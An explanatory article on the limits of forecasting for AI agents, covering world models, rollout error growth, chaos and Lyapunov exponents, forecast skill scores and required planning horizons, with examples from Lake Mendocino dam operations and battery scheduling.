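# How far ahead can an AI agent reliably foresee the consequences of its actions?

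## What it means for an agent to foresee consequences

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. To judge an action by its consequences before the agent acts, the agent or a person supervising it has to forecast them. Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach, and the point at which they are no longer good enough limits what an agent can know about the safety of its actions.

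*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) is a set of simulated practical tasks for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In one task, the agent runs a dam. Each day it receives the water level, a running average of past demand and the time of year, and it decides how much water to release. It does well if it meets the day's demand without letting the reservoir overflow or run short. Suppose the reservoir is nearly full in January and the agent proposes a large release. The current water level alone isn't enough to tell whether this is safe. The release may prevent a flood if a storm is coming, but it may leave a town short of water in September if the rest of the winter stays dry.

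Human operators faced this problem in 2013 at Lake Mendocino, a reservoir behind Coyote Valley Dam in northern California. *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*, an explainer from the California water-news site Maven's Notebook, reports that two large storms came a week apart early in the season, and the operators released water to free up space, as the dam's manual required. The year turned out to be one of the driest on record. The lake sank so far that the local water agency asked the state for permission to cut the flows it owed the river, according to the *FIRO PVA Executive Summary* from CW3E, a weather and water research centre in San Diego. The release protected against a flood within days but worsened the water shortage months later.

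### World models and rollouts

The *state* is everything about the world at one moment that bears on what happens next: the water in the lake, the wetness of the soil, the storm out at sea. An *action* is what the agent does, and a *policy* is the rule that picks an action from what the agent has observed so far. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the standard notation of control theory for the step from one moment to the next:

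s(t+1) = f( s(t), a(t), w(t) )

The next state depends on the present state s, the action a and a random disturbance w.

A *world model*, the agent's stand-in for f, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that living things carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, 2026). In machine learning, Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a controller an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats this early design as the core of the modern idea. Many of today's world models are large neural networks, but a world model can also be a simple formula. In *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic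 Exploration* (2026), a reservoir's next level is today's level plus inflow and rain, minus evaporation, release and overflow, kept between empty and full.

An agent can act well without an explicit world model. Salaorni and colleagues trained a dam agent that has none. It learned by trial and error which releases tend to work well, and over thirteen simulated years it avoided overflows much better than the simple rules they compared it with. But it does not compute next month's water level, so a supervisor who wants to know what a particular release will lead to has to get a forecast from another source.

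To predict more than one step ahead, an agent feeds each prediction back into its model, producing a sequence called a *rollout*. Suppose a lake holds 100 units and now contains 80, with 6 units flowing in and 2 going out each day. The model predicts 84 for tomorrow, uses that 84 to predict 88 for the next day, and reaches a full lake on day five. If true evaporation is one unit a day higher than the model assumes, the forecast is off by one unit on the first day and by five on the fifth. Errors in this model only add up, and they can disappear if a storm fills the lake both in the forecast and in reality. In other systems, each step multiplies the existing error, and the forecast fails much sooner.

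### Acting with and without new observations

An agent working in *open loop* makes a plan and carries it out without checking what happens along the way. An agent working in *closed loop* observes and replans as it goes. The usual closed-loop method is model predictive control, in which the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result, and plans again.

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) compared planning with and without feedback on sixteen tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach the situation shown in a goal image. With thirty-step rollouts, the planner succeeded in 36% of episodes when it saw only the first observation and then relied on its own predictions, and in 52% when it observed and replanned after every step. With five-step rollouts, the gain was smaller, from 23% to 30%. Feedback corrected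 the planner's estimate of the arm's position, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps, so a five-step rollout ended long before the goal.

Better prediction would not have fixed this, because a planner can be right about everything it predicts and still fail if it stops predicting too early. In a related test, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned world model with the simulator itself, which made every prediction exact. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps ahead to twenty.

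Acting in a closed loop also helps only while there is time to correct a mistake. The rules at Coyote Valley Dam cut releases to 25 cubic feet per second once the river downstream at Hopland reaches 8,000 cubic feet per second. An operator who waits to see how much rain falls may be unable to release much water as the lake fills. Reynolds, Sellars and colleagues (2016), in *Development of Forecast Information Requirements and Assessment of Current Forecast Skill*, therefore looked at releasing water before the storm.

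### Four sources of forecast error

A forecast starts from an inexact estimate of current conditions. The storms that matter at Lake Mendocino are atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that arrive from the Pacific. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) reports that weather satellites often cannot measure the water vapour, wind and temperature inside these storms, so aircraft and drifting buoys collect the missing data. Whatever they miss leaves an error in the forecast from the start.

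Every world model is inexact, since a computer cannot reproduce the whole world. For example, Reynolds and colleagues used a simple routing model to estimate how fast released water travels downstream. The model ignores runoff from tributaries along the way, which may be a sensible simplification but makes the model wrong whenever the tributaries are running high. Learned models have a further weakness in rollouts. Alrasheed and colleagues point out that a one-step predictor is trained only on states from real observations, but in a rollout it has to predict from its own imperfect output.

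**Randomness.** The bookkeeping model of the reservoir draws each day's rain from a probability distribution. Even an agent that knew the exact water level and had every equation right could predict only a range of future levels, with a probability for each. What counts as random depends partly on the modeller. A weather model, for example, calculates rain from the physics of the air instead of drawing it at random.

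**Other agents.** *MARLIN* (2025) describes a system in which a separate agent controls each of several connected reservoirs. Each agent observes its own state, a local weather forecast and, after a delay, the states of its upstream and downstream neighbours. Water released upstream flows into the reservoir downstream, and by the time an agent learns a neighbour's state, that neighbour may have opened or closed its gates again. Unlike rain, a neighbour can also respond to what the agent does, so a forecast that treats the neighbour's behaviour as fixed may go wrong because of the action the agent is evaluating.

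### When a tiny error grows exponentially

In a *chaotic* system, small errors in the estimate of the starting state grow exponentially, even if the model is exact, nothing is random and no other agent interferes. Better instruments can reduce the initial error, but because of this growth they help surprisingly little.

The logistic map shows how a small measurement error can grow until it ruins a forecast. The map takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 4x(1−x), which becomes the next x. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. Suppose an agent measures the starting value as 0.3 when it is really 0.3000001. After ten steps, the forecast is still within 0.0001 of the true value. After twenty, the forecast is 0.94 and the true value is 0.88. After twenty-three, the forecast is 0.86 and the true value is 0.07.

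One step multiplies a small error in x by the absolute value of 4−8x, which is almost four when x is near 0 or 1 and almost zero when x is near one half. Over a long run the typical factor is exactly two, because if x is written as sin²θ, the rule doubles the angle θ and any error in it. Twenty-three doublings multiply an error by about 8.4 million, which turns one ten-millionth into 0.84, most of the range that x can cover. Mathematicians call the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states move apart the *Lyapunov exponent*. Here it is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per step. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten steps.

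Some properties of the map are still easy to predict. From almost any starting value, the long-run average of x settles at 0.5. An agent that has no idea what x will be at step fifty can therefore forecast the average of x over the next ten thousand steps with little error. Similarly, nobody can say today whether it will rain on Lake Mendocino on a given day next January, but January there will almost certainly be wetter than July.

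### The reliable horizon and the required horizon

A forecast's *tolerance* is the largest error that leaves it accurate enough for the decision, and its *lead time* is the time between the present and the moment it predicts. The *reliable horizon* is the longest lead time at which the error stays within the tolerance. If the agent with the logistic map can accept an error of 0.1, its reliable horizon in the example above is twenty steps. When errors grow at a steady exponential rate, the horizon can be calculated from the starting error, the tolerance and that rate. Weather forecasters also run an *ensemble*, a set of many forecasts started from slightly different states, and observe how quickly the forecasts diverge.

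The *required horizon* of a decision is the shortest look-ahead beyond which further information about the future would not change that decision. Operations research has a similar concept, the "minimum forecast horizon". In *How long is long enough?*, Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024) study when to charge and discharge an energy store as prices change, and define this horizon as the shortest planning period that gives the best decision now whatever prices do afterwards. They test a planning period by solving the problem twice, once forcing the store to end the period as empty as possible and once as full as possible. If both solutions can leave the same amount of energy in the store at the end of the stretch the operator must commit to now, the period is long enough. They also show that such a horizon may not exist, so for some decisions no finite look-ahead is certain to be enough. *Mapping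 High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a battery that fills and empties quickly needs little look-ahead even with perfect foresight, while slower stores need much more and so are more exposed to bad forecasts.

An agent can establish by forecast that an action is safe only if its forecasts are reliable as far ahead as the decision requires. Reynolds and colleagues worked out both horizons for Coyote Valley Dam. Releasing about 5,000 acre-feet of water (some six million cubic metres) takes 40 hours, and the water then has to pass the flood-prone towns downstream before the storm arrives. They estimated that operators need four to seven days' notice. They also found that forecasts of heavy rain issued between 2000 and 2016 were reliable two and a half to four days ahead. On those figures, an operator who waited for a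 reliable storm forecast would usually have received it too late, though forecasts have improved since.

Some AI safety proposals approve or block an agent's actions based on the harm those actions are predicted to cause. Such a check is reliable only as far ahead as its forecast is. If a decision requires looking further ahead, approval means only that the forecast included no harm in the period it covered.

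At Lake Mendocino, Reynolds and colleagues found that forecasts of no significant rain were very accurate out to five days. The worst five-day forecast missed by three inches of rain, or roughly 5,000 acre-feet of unexpected inflow. These forecasts are accurate enough for deciding when to keep water. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, the rule is to hold extra water as long as no major storm is due for several days and there is time to release it safely before the next one. Scripps Institution of Oceanography reported that since October 2025 the dam's manual has let operators hold up to 11,650 additional acre-feet when the forecasts indicate that it is safe.

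## Deciding what to foresee and how accurately

At Lake Mendocino, forecasts of dry weather stay reliable for longer than forecasts of heavy rain, though both come from the same kind of weather model. A single number for how far ahead the weather there can be predicted would therefore mean little without first specifying the quantity to predict, the error to tolerate, the baseline the forecast must beat, and the lead time the decision needs. For example, an operator deciding whether to keep extra water behind the dam might predict the total inflow over the next five days, accept an error up to the amount the dam can release before a storm, and use the average inflow for the time of year as the baseline. The forecast would have to come early enough to allow that release.

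### One system, many horizons

The lake in the earlier example holds 100 units and contains 80. The model predicts a gain of 4 units a day, but the true gain is 3. With a tolerance of two units, the forecast of the exact level fails on day three. The answer to "Is the lake full?" is right through day four, wrong on days five and six, and right again from day seven, when the real lake fills too. The answer to "Will the lake fill within ten days?" is right from the start. A yes-or-no forecast can stay correct after the numerical forecast behind it has failed, unless the outcome is close to the threshold, where a small error can make the answer wrong.

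How often the lake fills in a typical winter is a different kind of question, like the long-run average of the logistic map. An agent can answer it from old records without knowing today's water level, and the answer holds as long as the climate and the dam's rules stay the same.

Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, measured these differences for the real atmosphere. They compared 107 ensemble forecasts from one year, each 32 days long, with a reference ensemble built from past weather at the same time of year. Their "forecast skill horizon" is the lead time at which the forecast probabilities stop being significantly better than the reference. For air temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, in the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, the horizon was 16.5 days for the value at one place and moment and 25 days for an eight-day average. Removing all detail smaller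 than about 3,000 kilometres from the momentary map gave 23 days. Combining this smoothing with the eight-day average pushed the horizon past 28 days, the longest lead time they could check. Across several variables and regions, each extra day of averaging added about half a day to the horizon.

Some large patterns can be forecast even further ahead. Buizza and Leutbecher cite skilful forecasts out to about 27 days for the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pulse of tropical storms that travels eastward, and months ahead for the sea temperatures of El Niño. The ocean and sea ice change slowly, so they can shift the odds of different kinds of weather long after the daily details have become unpredictable. But a longer forecast is useful only if the coarser quantity it predicts is enough to make the decision. A dam operator can't use a good forecast of average rainfall over eight days to work out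 which day the flood will come.

The horizon also depends on how the model's output is processed. Buizza and Leutbecher found that subtracting the model's usual error for the place, season and lead time extended the horizon for eight-day average temperatures in the tropics from 6.5 days to more than 28.

### Skill against a simple baseline

A forecast can be accurate without giving its user any new information. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather and climate research centre, distinguishes a forecast's quality (how well it matches what happened) from its value to a decision-maker. Its example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but has almost no value.

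Forecasters measure *skill*, which is accuracy relative to a simple baseline. Two common baselines are *persistence*, which assumes that conditions will stay as they are now, and *climatology*, the average for that place and time of year. Persistence is usually harder to beat over a few hours, and climatology over a few weeks, so anyone claiming a long forecast horizon needs to compare their forecasts with both.

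The usual measure for weather maps is the *anomaly correlation coefficient*, or ACC. An anomaly is a departure from climatology. If f′ is the forecast minus climatology, o′ is the observation minus climatology, and w is a weight for the area that each point on the map covers, then

ACC = Σ w f′ o′ / √( Σ w f′² × Σ w o′² )

The sums run over all points on the map. Suppose the forecast for three equally weighted towns is 2 degrees warmer than normal, normal and 3 degrees warmer, and they turn out 3 degrees warmer, 1 degree colder and 2 degrees warmer. The top of the fraction is 6 + 0 + 6 = 12, the bottom is √(13 × 14), or about 13.5, and the ACC is 0.89. A perfect forecast scores 1, and *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for AI weather models, gives a forecast of climatology a score of 0. Without subtracting normal temperatures, almost any forecast would get a high score over a full year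 because winter is colder than summer.

According to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the predicted positions of large weather systems no longer have value for forecasting when the anomaly correlation, a measure of how well a forecast matches the observed departures from normal conditions, is below 0.6. ECMWF's single forecast typically falls to 0.6 on day eight or nine, and the mean of its ensemble does so on about day ten. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) applies the same threshold to an AI weather model.

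Forecasters found the 0.6 threshold empirically, according to an appendix to the centre's user guide, ECMWF (2015), and a short calculation shows roughly where it lies. If the forecast has no average error and its anomalies are as large as the real ones, with typical size A, then the root-mean-square error is A√(2(1 − ACC)). At an ACC of 0.6 this is 0.89A. At 0.5 it equals A, which is the error of forecasting climatology, the seasonal average. At 0 it reaches 1.41A, so when a detailed forecast has lost all its information, its error is 41% larger than that of climatology. Buizza and Leutbecher found horizons of two to three weeks partly because they required only that probabilities be better than climatology. The 0.6 threshold is stricter and gives eight to ten days. Neither standard is automatically the right tolerance for a dam or for any other decision.

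There is also a ceiling on skill that no improvement to the model can lift. *Potential predictability* is the share of a quantity's variation that comes from predictable causes and not from random noise. Compo and Sardeshmukh (2004) use the ratio S of the predictable signal to the noise, and they give the correlation that a perfect model should achieve with the mean of n forecasts:

r = S² / √( (S² + 1)(S² + 1/n) )

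With a very large ensemble, r reaches 0.6 when S is 0.75, which means that 36% of the variance is predictable. A single forecast from the same perfect model has an r of only 0.36, because it contains random noise that averaging would have removed. If S is below 0.75 at the lead time a decision needs, r cannot reach 0.6.

### How far ahead the decision has to look

The required horizon depends on the decision, and the scheduling literature defines it exactly. In the energy-storage problem that Prat and colleagues study, the operator commits to a schedule for the next H hours, using a forecast Ĉ of the prices over the next T hours. Write D(T, Ĉ) for the set of best schedules for those first H hours when the plan stops at T, and D(∞, C) for the best ones given all prices C for ever after. The look-ahead T is long enough if

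D(T, Ĉ) ⊆ D(∞, C) for every C that matches Ĉ up to hour T

The required horizon is the smallest T that meets this condition. In the paper's illustration, the operator commits to 24 hours at a time. A 36-hour look-ahead is too short, because two price series that agree for 36 hours and then differ require different amounts of stored energy within the first 24. With a 48-hour look-ahead, the two plotted continuations lead to the same schedule for the first day. This suggests that 48 hours may be enough but doesn't prove it, because the condition must hold for every possible continuation.

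Sometimes the right choice now depends on what happens after the forecast ends, however large T is. Suppose a half-full battery can fill or empty in an hour and loses a fifth of its energy over a full cycle of charging and discharging. The price is 100 now and stays between 80 and 100 in every later hour of the forecast. An operator who wants the battery empty at the end should sell now, at the best price. One who wants it full should keep the charge, because buying it back would cost more than the sale brings in.

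Using Danish electricity prices from late 2024, Prat and colleagues often found that the required horizon exceeded the customary 48 hours, and it once reached 410. The order of the prices mattered as well as their size. For one day in January 2024, the horizon was 88 hours, but rearranging the same later prices moved it to anywhere from 36 to 91. Limiting the look-ahead to 48 hours cost a fast, efficient battery 0.1% of its profit over three months, but it cost a slow, leaky store 49%. These figures assume correct price forecasts. De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the most profitable look-ahead gets shorter as forecasts get worse, even though the decision may still depend on what happens later.

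### The effect of an action is a difference between two futures

So far the forecasts have been of what will happen. To judge an action, an agent has to compare what will happen if it acts with what will happen if it doesn't. Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, write the average effect at time t as

E( Y at time t with the action − Y at time t without it )

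where Y is the outcome and E stands for the average. The effect is a function of time. In their example a treatment shrinks a tumour by 60%, but the tumour regrows along its old curve towards the same final size, and the effect fades to nothing. A treatment that lowered the maximum size the tumour can reach would have a lasting effect, because it changes how the system works as well as its present state.

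In a chaotic system, the futures with and without an action diverge, whatever the action is. In *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) simulated the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. They estimated its path from noisy observations, then predicted the path it would have taken if one starting value had been larger by 0.0001. Even with the true equations and parameters, the predictions left the correct path after about 500 steps. They left it after about 300 steps with estimated parameters, and after about 10 with parameters drawn at random from the range the data allowed. The estimate of the original path stayed accurate throughout, so an agent can evidently track the present well and still be wrong about what a slightly different action would have led to. In a non-chaotic model of growth towards a limit, the predictions stayed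 close to the correct path.

Weather researchers can mistake this separation for the effect of a change they made. Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues (2018) found in *Seeding Chaos* that any difference between two runs of a weather model sends tiny changes through all its variables, many times faster than sound. Where there is rain or convection, this numerical noise can grow until the two runs show visibly different weather. A researcher who has changed the soil moisture in one place to imitate irrigation may then wrongly attribute a distant storm to the irrigation.

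The comparison therefore has to be between the distribution of outcomes with the action and the distribution without it. *Cause-and-effect of linear mechanisms sustaining wall turbulence* (2020) takes this approach to turbulent flow, measuring an intervention by how it changes the flow's statistics rather than individual events. In practice, one runs many simulations with the action and many without it, then compares the average outcomes and how often each group ends in harm.

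A simple example shows how an effect fades. A lake starts at its normal level and overflows at 16 units above it. Each day, a tenth of any departure from normal disappears, and random inflow adds a change with a standard deviation of 3 units. An agent holds back 10 extra units today. After t days, the average effect of this action is 10 × 0.9ᵗ units, while the standard deviation of the background variation grows towards 6.9 units.

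| Days ahead | Average effect on level | Background standard deviation | Chance that a random future with the action has the higher level | Chance of being above the overflow mark, without and with the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 98% | 0.0% and 1.0% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 77% | 0.2% and 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 65% | 0.7% and 2.6% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 55% | 1.0% and 1.5% |
| 30 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 52% | 1.0% and 1.2% |

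By day 20, the lake's level is almost no evidence of whether the agent held the water back. It would take about 250 simulated futures with the action and 250 without it for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, and by day 30 about 2,100 of each. Yet on day 20 the risk of overflow is still more than 50% higher than it would have been without the action. In this simple lake, replaying the same random inflows with and without the action avoids the need for so many simulations, because the difference is exactly 10 × 0.9ᵗ every time. This doesn't work in a chaotic system, because the two runs soon differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the size of the action.

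Some small effects don't fade. *Koopman Representations for Early Outbreak Warning and Minimal Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) simulates epidemics in which one person stays at home for one day. That day can determine whether a major outbreak follows if the epidemic is near the threshold for one, but it may change almost nothing if the epidemic is far from that threshold. How long an action keeps mattering therefore depends on the state in which the agent takes it.

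### Mistakes at this stage and how they show

**Average accuracy can hide a failure to foresee rare harms.** If an action causes serious harm once in a thousand uses, a forecast of "no harm" every time is 99.9% accurate. Counting only the harmful cases reveals that the forecast caught none of them. Average scores can hide missed risks in tests of language-model agents in the same way. CAWCR notes that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event can be right when a miss would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, although scores based on squared error penalize this heavily. It suggests using the hit rate instead, but false alarms also need to be counted, because a forecast that always warned of the event would never miss it. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) uses a score that gives extra weight to extreme conditions. Testing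 forecasts of rare events takes a lot of data. *WeatherBench 2* describes one year as enough for most of its measures but not for hurricanes or heat waves.

An action can also do harm without changing the average outcome. Suppose the agent at the lake changes the dam's rules so that only a twentieth of any departure from the average level disappears each day. The average level stays the same, but its long-run standard deviation rises from 6.9 to 9.6 units, and the chance of the lake being above the overflow mark on a given day rises from 1.0% to 4.8% and stays there.

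**The baseline is too weak.** *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) measured anomalies from a single all-year average. On that measure, a table of averages for each week of the year scored 0.65 for the pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up, above the 0.6 threshold without any forecasting. Scoring a trivial method like this alongside the real forecast shows when the baseline is too weak.

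**The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) doesn't measure whether predicted anomalies are the right size.** If every predicted anomaly is half as large as the real one, the ACC is still a perfect 1, but a flood forecast with that fault would be dangerous. A high ACC with a large root-mean-square error reveals the fault. Squared error favours forecasts that are smoother than real weather and so leave out the extremes. Comparing how much the forecasts vary with how much the weather varies reveals this smoothing.

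**The difference between a single pair of runs is treated as the action's effect.** A good check is to make a dummy change, such as altering the last decimal place of one temperature. If that produces as large a difference as the action did, the original difference is noise.

**An effect can be missed if it is measured at the wrong time.** A supervisor who checked the lake only on day 30 would conclude that holding back the water had been harmless, even though it increased the risk of overflow most in the first ten days. Plotting the effect at several lead times shows whether it has faded, has yet to appear, or never existed.

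## Measuring how fast forecast errors grow

Once a supervisor has chosen what to forecast and how large an error to accept, the next step is to work out how long the forecast stays within that error. If errors grow at a steady exponential rate, this takes three numbers: the first error ε, the tolerance δ and the Lyapunov exponent λ. After a time t the error is ε e^(λt). The reliable horizon T is the time at which it reaches δ, so ε e^(λT) = δ. Dividing by ε and taking logarithms gives

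T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Then λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. If the initial error is 1% of the tolerance, δ/ε is 100 and the forecast stays within tolerance for 13.3 days. Instruments that are ten times more accurate raise δ/ε to 1,000 but add only 6.6 days, and the next tenfold improvement adds another 6.6. If errors doubled every four days instead, all these horizons would be twice as long.

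The formula also works for the logistic map, where λ is 0.69 per step. With an initial error of one ten-millionth and a tolerance of 0.1, it gives a limit of 19.9 steps, close to the twenty that the forecast lasted in the earlier example.

The formula holds only while errors are small. Once two forecasts are as far apart as two randomly chosen states, the error stops growing. The formula also uses one growth rate for errors of every size, which is wrong for systems where smaller-scale errors grow faster.

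### Pinball and the limits of intelligence

Even with perfect engineering, the initial error would be about the size of an atom. A simplified game of pinball shows how little that precision would help. A ball bounces without friction among three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm, separated by gaps L of 5 cm. If the ball is a small distance d off its predicted path, it hits a disc where the surface is turned by an angle of at least d/R from the surface at the predicted point. Reflection doubles that angle, so by the time the ball reaches the next disc, it is off by at least 2Ld/R, which is five times d.

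An initial error of one ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disc may miss it completely. A more realistic initial error of a hundredth of a millimetre reaches 2 cm in fewer than five bounces. Reducing that error 100,000-fold, to the width of an atom, extends the forecast by only about seven bounces.

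Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits how well any intelligence can predict some domains, however much computing power it has. They accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path isn't. They also think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. This claim about behaviour is much less certain than the pinball calculation. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but Heninger and Johnson leave open whether the brain as a whole does.

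Good pinball players can keep the ball in play without predicting twelve bounces. They catch it on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that brings it back, and keep it away from the chaotic part of the table. Experts can reportedly keep a ball in play for days. An agent could control the ball among the discs too, if it could see the ball and push it after every bounce. It would then have to predict only one bounce at a time, over which an error of 0.01 mm grows to 0.05 mm. A small, well-timed push would have a large effect because the ball's path is so sensitive to small changes, which is also why long forecasts fail. Engineers use fast feedback of this kind to hold chaotic plasma in place in experimental fusion reactors.

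This reply is right that a limit on prediction doesn't set an equal limit on what an agent can achieve. But it depends on the agent being able to observe and act quickly enough, or having a predictable region to stay in. It also doesn't help much with approving a plan in advance, because a supervisor who trusts the player's skill can expect the ball to stay in play but can't tell where it will go.

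### When the model adds an error at every step

The pinball calculation assumes an exact model. A learned model makes a new error at every step, and each later step then stretches or shrinks that error along with the rest. Suppose that one step multiplies any existing error by at most L and adds a new error of at most ε. Starting from an exact state, the error is at most ε after one step, Lε + ε after two, and L²ε + Lε + ε after three. After H steps it is at most

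ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε (L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

The right-hand side comes from multiplying the sum in brackets by L and subtracting the original sum, which leaves only L^H − 1. If L is 1, the total is Hε. When the starting state is also wrong, *SJEPA* (2026) adds the initial error multiplied by L^H. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this kind of bound for learned models to Asadi and colleagues (2018).

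With a new error of 0.01 at each step, the value of L makes an enormous difference:

| Effect of one step on existing errors | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps | Steps within a tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding, L = 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 7 |
| Neutral, L = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Contracting, L = 0.9 | 0.07 | just under 0.10 | no limit |

The lake whose model underestimated evaporation is neutral until it fills, because each day adds one more unit of error. The lake that loses a tenth of any departure from its normal level each day is contracting, with L = 0.9. Its old errors shrink as new ones arrive, so the total error settles at a fixed value above zero.

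A more accurate model therefore extends the forecast horizon much further in some systems than in others. Cutting the one-step error to 0.001 extends the horizon from 10 steps to 100 in the neutral system, but only from 7 to 25 in the expanding one.

These figures are upper bounds, and real errors may be much smaller. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) points out that the bound assumes errors from different steps never cancel. The bound also uses the largest stretch possible at any state, whereas λ comes from the average. In the logistic map, the largest stretch is a factor of four, twice the typical one, so the earlier forecast's guaranteed horizon would be just under ten steps, half the real one.

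Predicting the state many steps ahead in a single jump avoids feeding errors back into the model. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) tries this and notes that the relation between the present and a distant future can be much harder to learn than a single step. A single jump also can't correct an error in the starting state, which the real dynamics magnify whatever the prediction method. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reviews several remedies for accumulating error and finds that none eliminates it.

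### Does the system or the model matter more?

In most systems, errors grow in some directions and shrink in others. A system with forty variables has forty Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction, which together form its *spectrum*. The largest exponent eventually dominates the error in the full state, but an agent may only need to predict a quantity that depends on directions in which errors grow more slowly.

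In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) built a test system in which one part doubled an angle at each step, one rotated steadily, one shrank towards a fixed point, and one never changed. A learned model could forecast the doubling part for only 3 to 10 steps, depending on the error tolerance, but it could forecast the shrinking part for all 90 steps of the test. Wang also proves that if a quantity such as energy stays constant in reality, and the model changes it by at most η per step, the error in that quantity after T steps is at most Tη, even if the rest of the system is chaotic. For example, an agent could know the total energy of a set of colliding balls long after it had lost track of their positions.

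Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) looked for the main cause of growing forecast errors. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, they trained neural networks on a simulated system of three linked variables and varied its *eigenvalue*, which here determines whether a disturbance eventually dies away or grows. When the eigenvalue was well below one, the forecast error soon levelled off. The error rose sharply as the eigenvalue approached one. Above one, the forecasts diverged so quickly that plotting the error was impractical.

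Other changes mattered less. More random noise raised the general level of error but didn't make forecasts diverge faster. Going from 3 variables to 81 had little effect on the growth rate, as long as the links between the variables didn't become stronger overall. The depth and size of the network and the amount of training data also made little difference on this simple system. On simulated robots, the choice of model could matter a great deal, but no type of model was best on all of them. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the system's dynamics affect the error most. They added that when errors did level off, they were usually already too large for the forecast to be useful for control.

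A later comparison found much larger differences between models. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of network on the same randomly collected data from simple simulated worlds. Each network received ten true states and then predicted the next ninety. For a rotating solid body, the mean squared error was 0.084 for a recurrent network and about 0.0000001 for MoSim, a network that learns continuous equations of motion. On the video game Pong, where objects change direction abruptly, MoSim had the largest error of the four, eight times that of the best model.

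MoSim's errors also started low but then grew exponentially, while those of the other three networks changed less as the forecasts got longer. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because MoSim predicts each state from the previous one alone, which leaves little chance to correct errors. In a world with a spinning object, errors eventually fell, as expected in a contracting system, probably because the object came to rest.

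The choice of model can matter a great deal, but most of the *SmallWorlds* figures combine a model's initial accuracy with how fast its errors grow. A good score on the first few steps is little evidence of slow error growth. Suppose one model has a one-step error of 0.001 and L = 1.2, and another has a one-step error of 0.01 and L = 1.05. After ten steps, the error bound is 0.03 for the first model and 0.13 for the second. After fifty steps, it is 45 for the first and 2 for the second. Anyone choosing between models should compare them at the lead time the decision requires.

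### Estimating the exponent

The most direct way to estimate λ is to run a simulator or a learned model twice from almost the same state.

1. Let the system run until it has settled into its usual behaviour, then copy the state and change the copy very slightly.
2. Run both versions with the same actions and the same random draws, and record the distance between them at each step.
3. Plot the logarithm of the distance against time. After a short irregular start it should rise in a roughly straight line, then flatten when the two runs are as different as they can get.
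4. Measure the slope of the straight part, and average it over many starting states. This slope is λ.

If the straight part is too short to measure well, one can shrink the gap back to its original size every few steps, keeping its direction, and average the logarithms of the growth factors between resets. Wang instead records how long errors of several initial sizes ε take to reach a fixed limit. These times lie on a line with slope 1/λ when plotted against ln(1/ε).

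The second method uses the *Jacobian*, a table of derivatives that describes how a small change in each variable of the present state would alter each variable of the next. The method starts with a small arrow that represents an error. At each state, it multiplies the arrow by the Jacobian, records the factor by which the arrow's length changed, and rescales the arrow to length one. The average logarithm of these factors is the largest exponent. Getting the whole spectrum requires following as many arrows as there are variables and making them perpendicular again after each step. Software can calculate the Jacobian of a neural network automatically, so this method needs no new data from the real system.

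Short samples can give a misleading estimate of the exponent. The logistic map has only one variable, so its Jacobian is just 4−8x. Starting from 0.3, the first three steps multiply a small error by 1.6, 2.72 and 0.30, ignoring signs. The average logarithm of these factors is 0.74 after two steps and 0.09 after three, while the long-run value is 0.69. Stopping after three steps would therefore give a horizon almost eight times too long. A short sample can also give too high an exponent. In one of Wang's tests on the Lorenz system, an early stretch of data gave about 3.7, when the true value is 0.91. Measuring too late makes the exponent too small, because the data then include the flat part of the curve, where the error has stopped growing.

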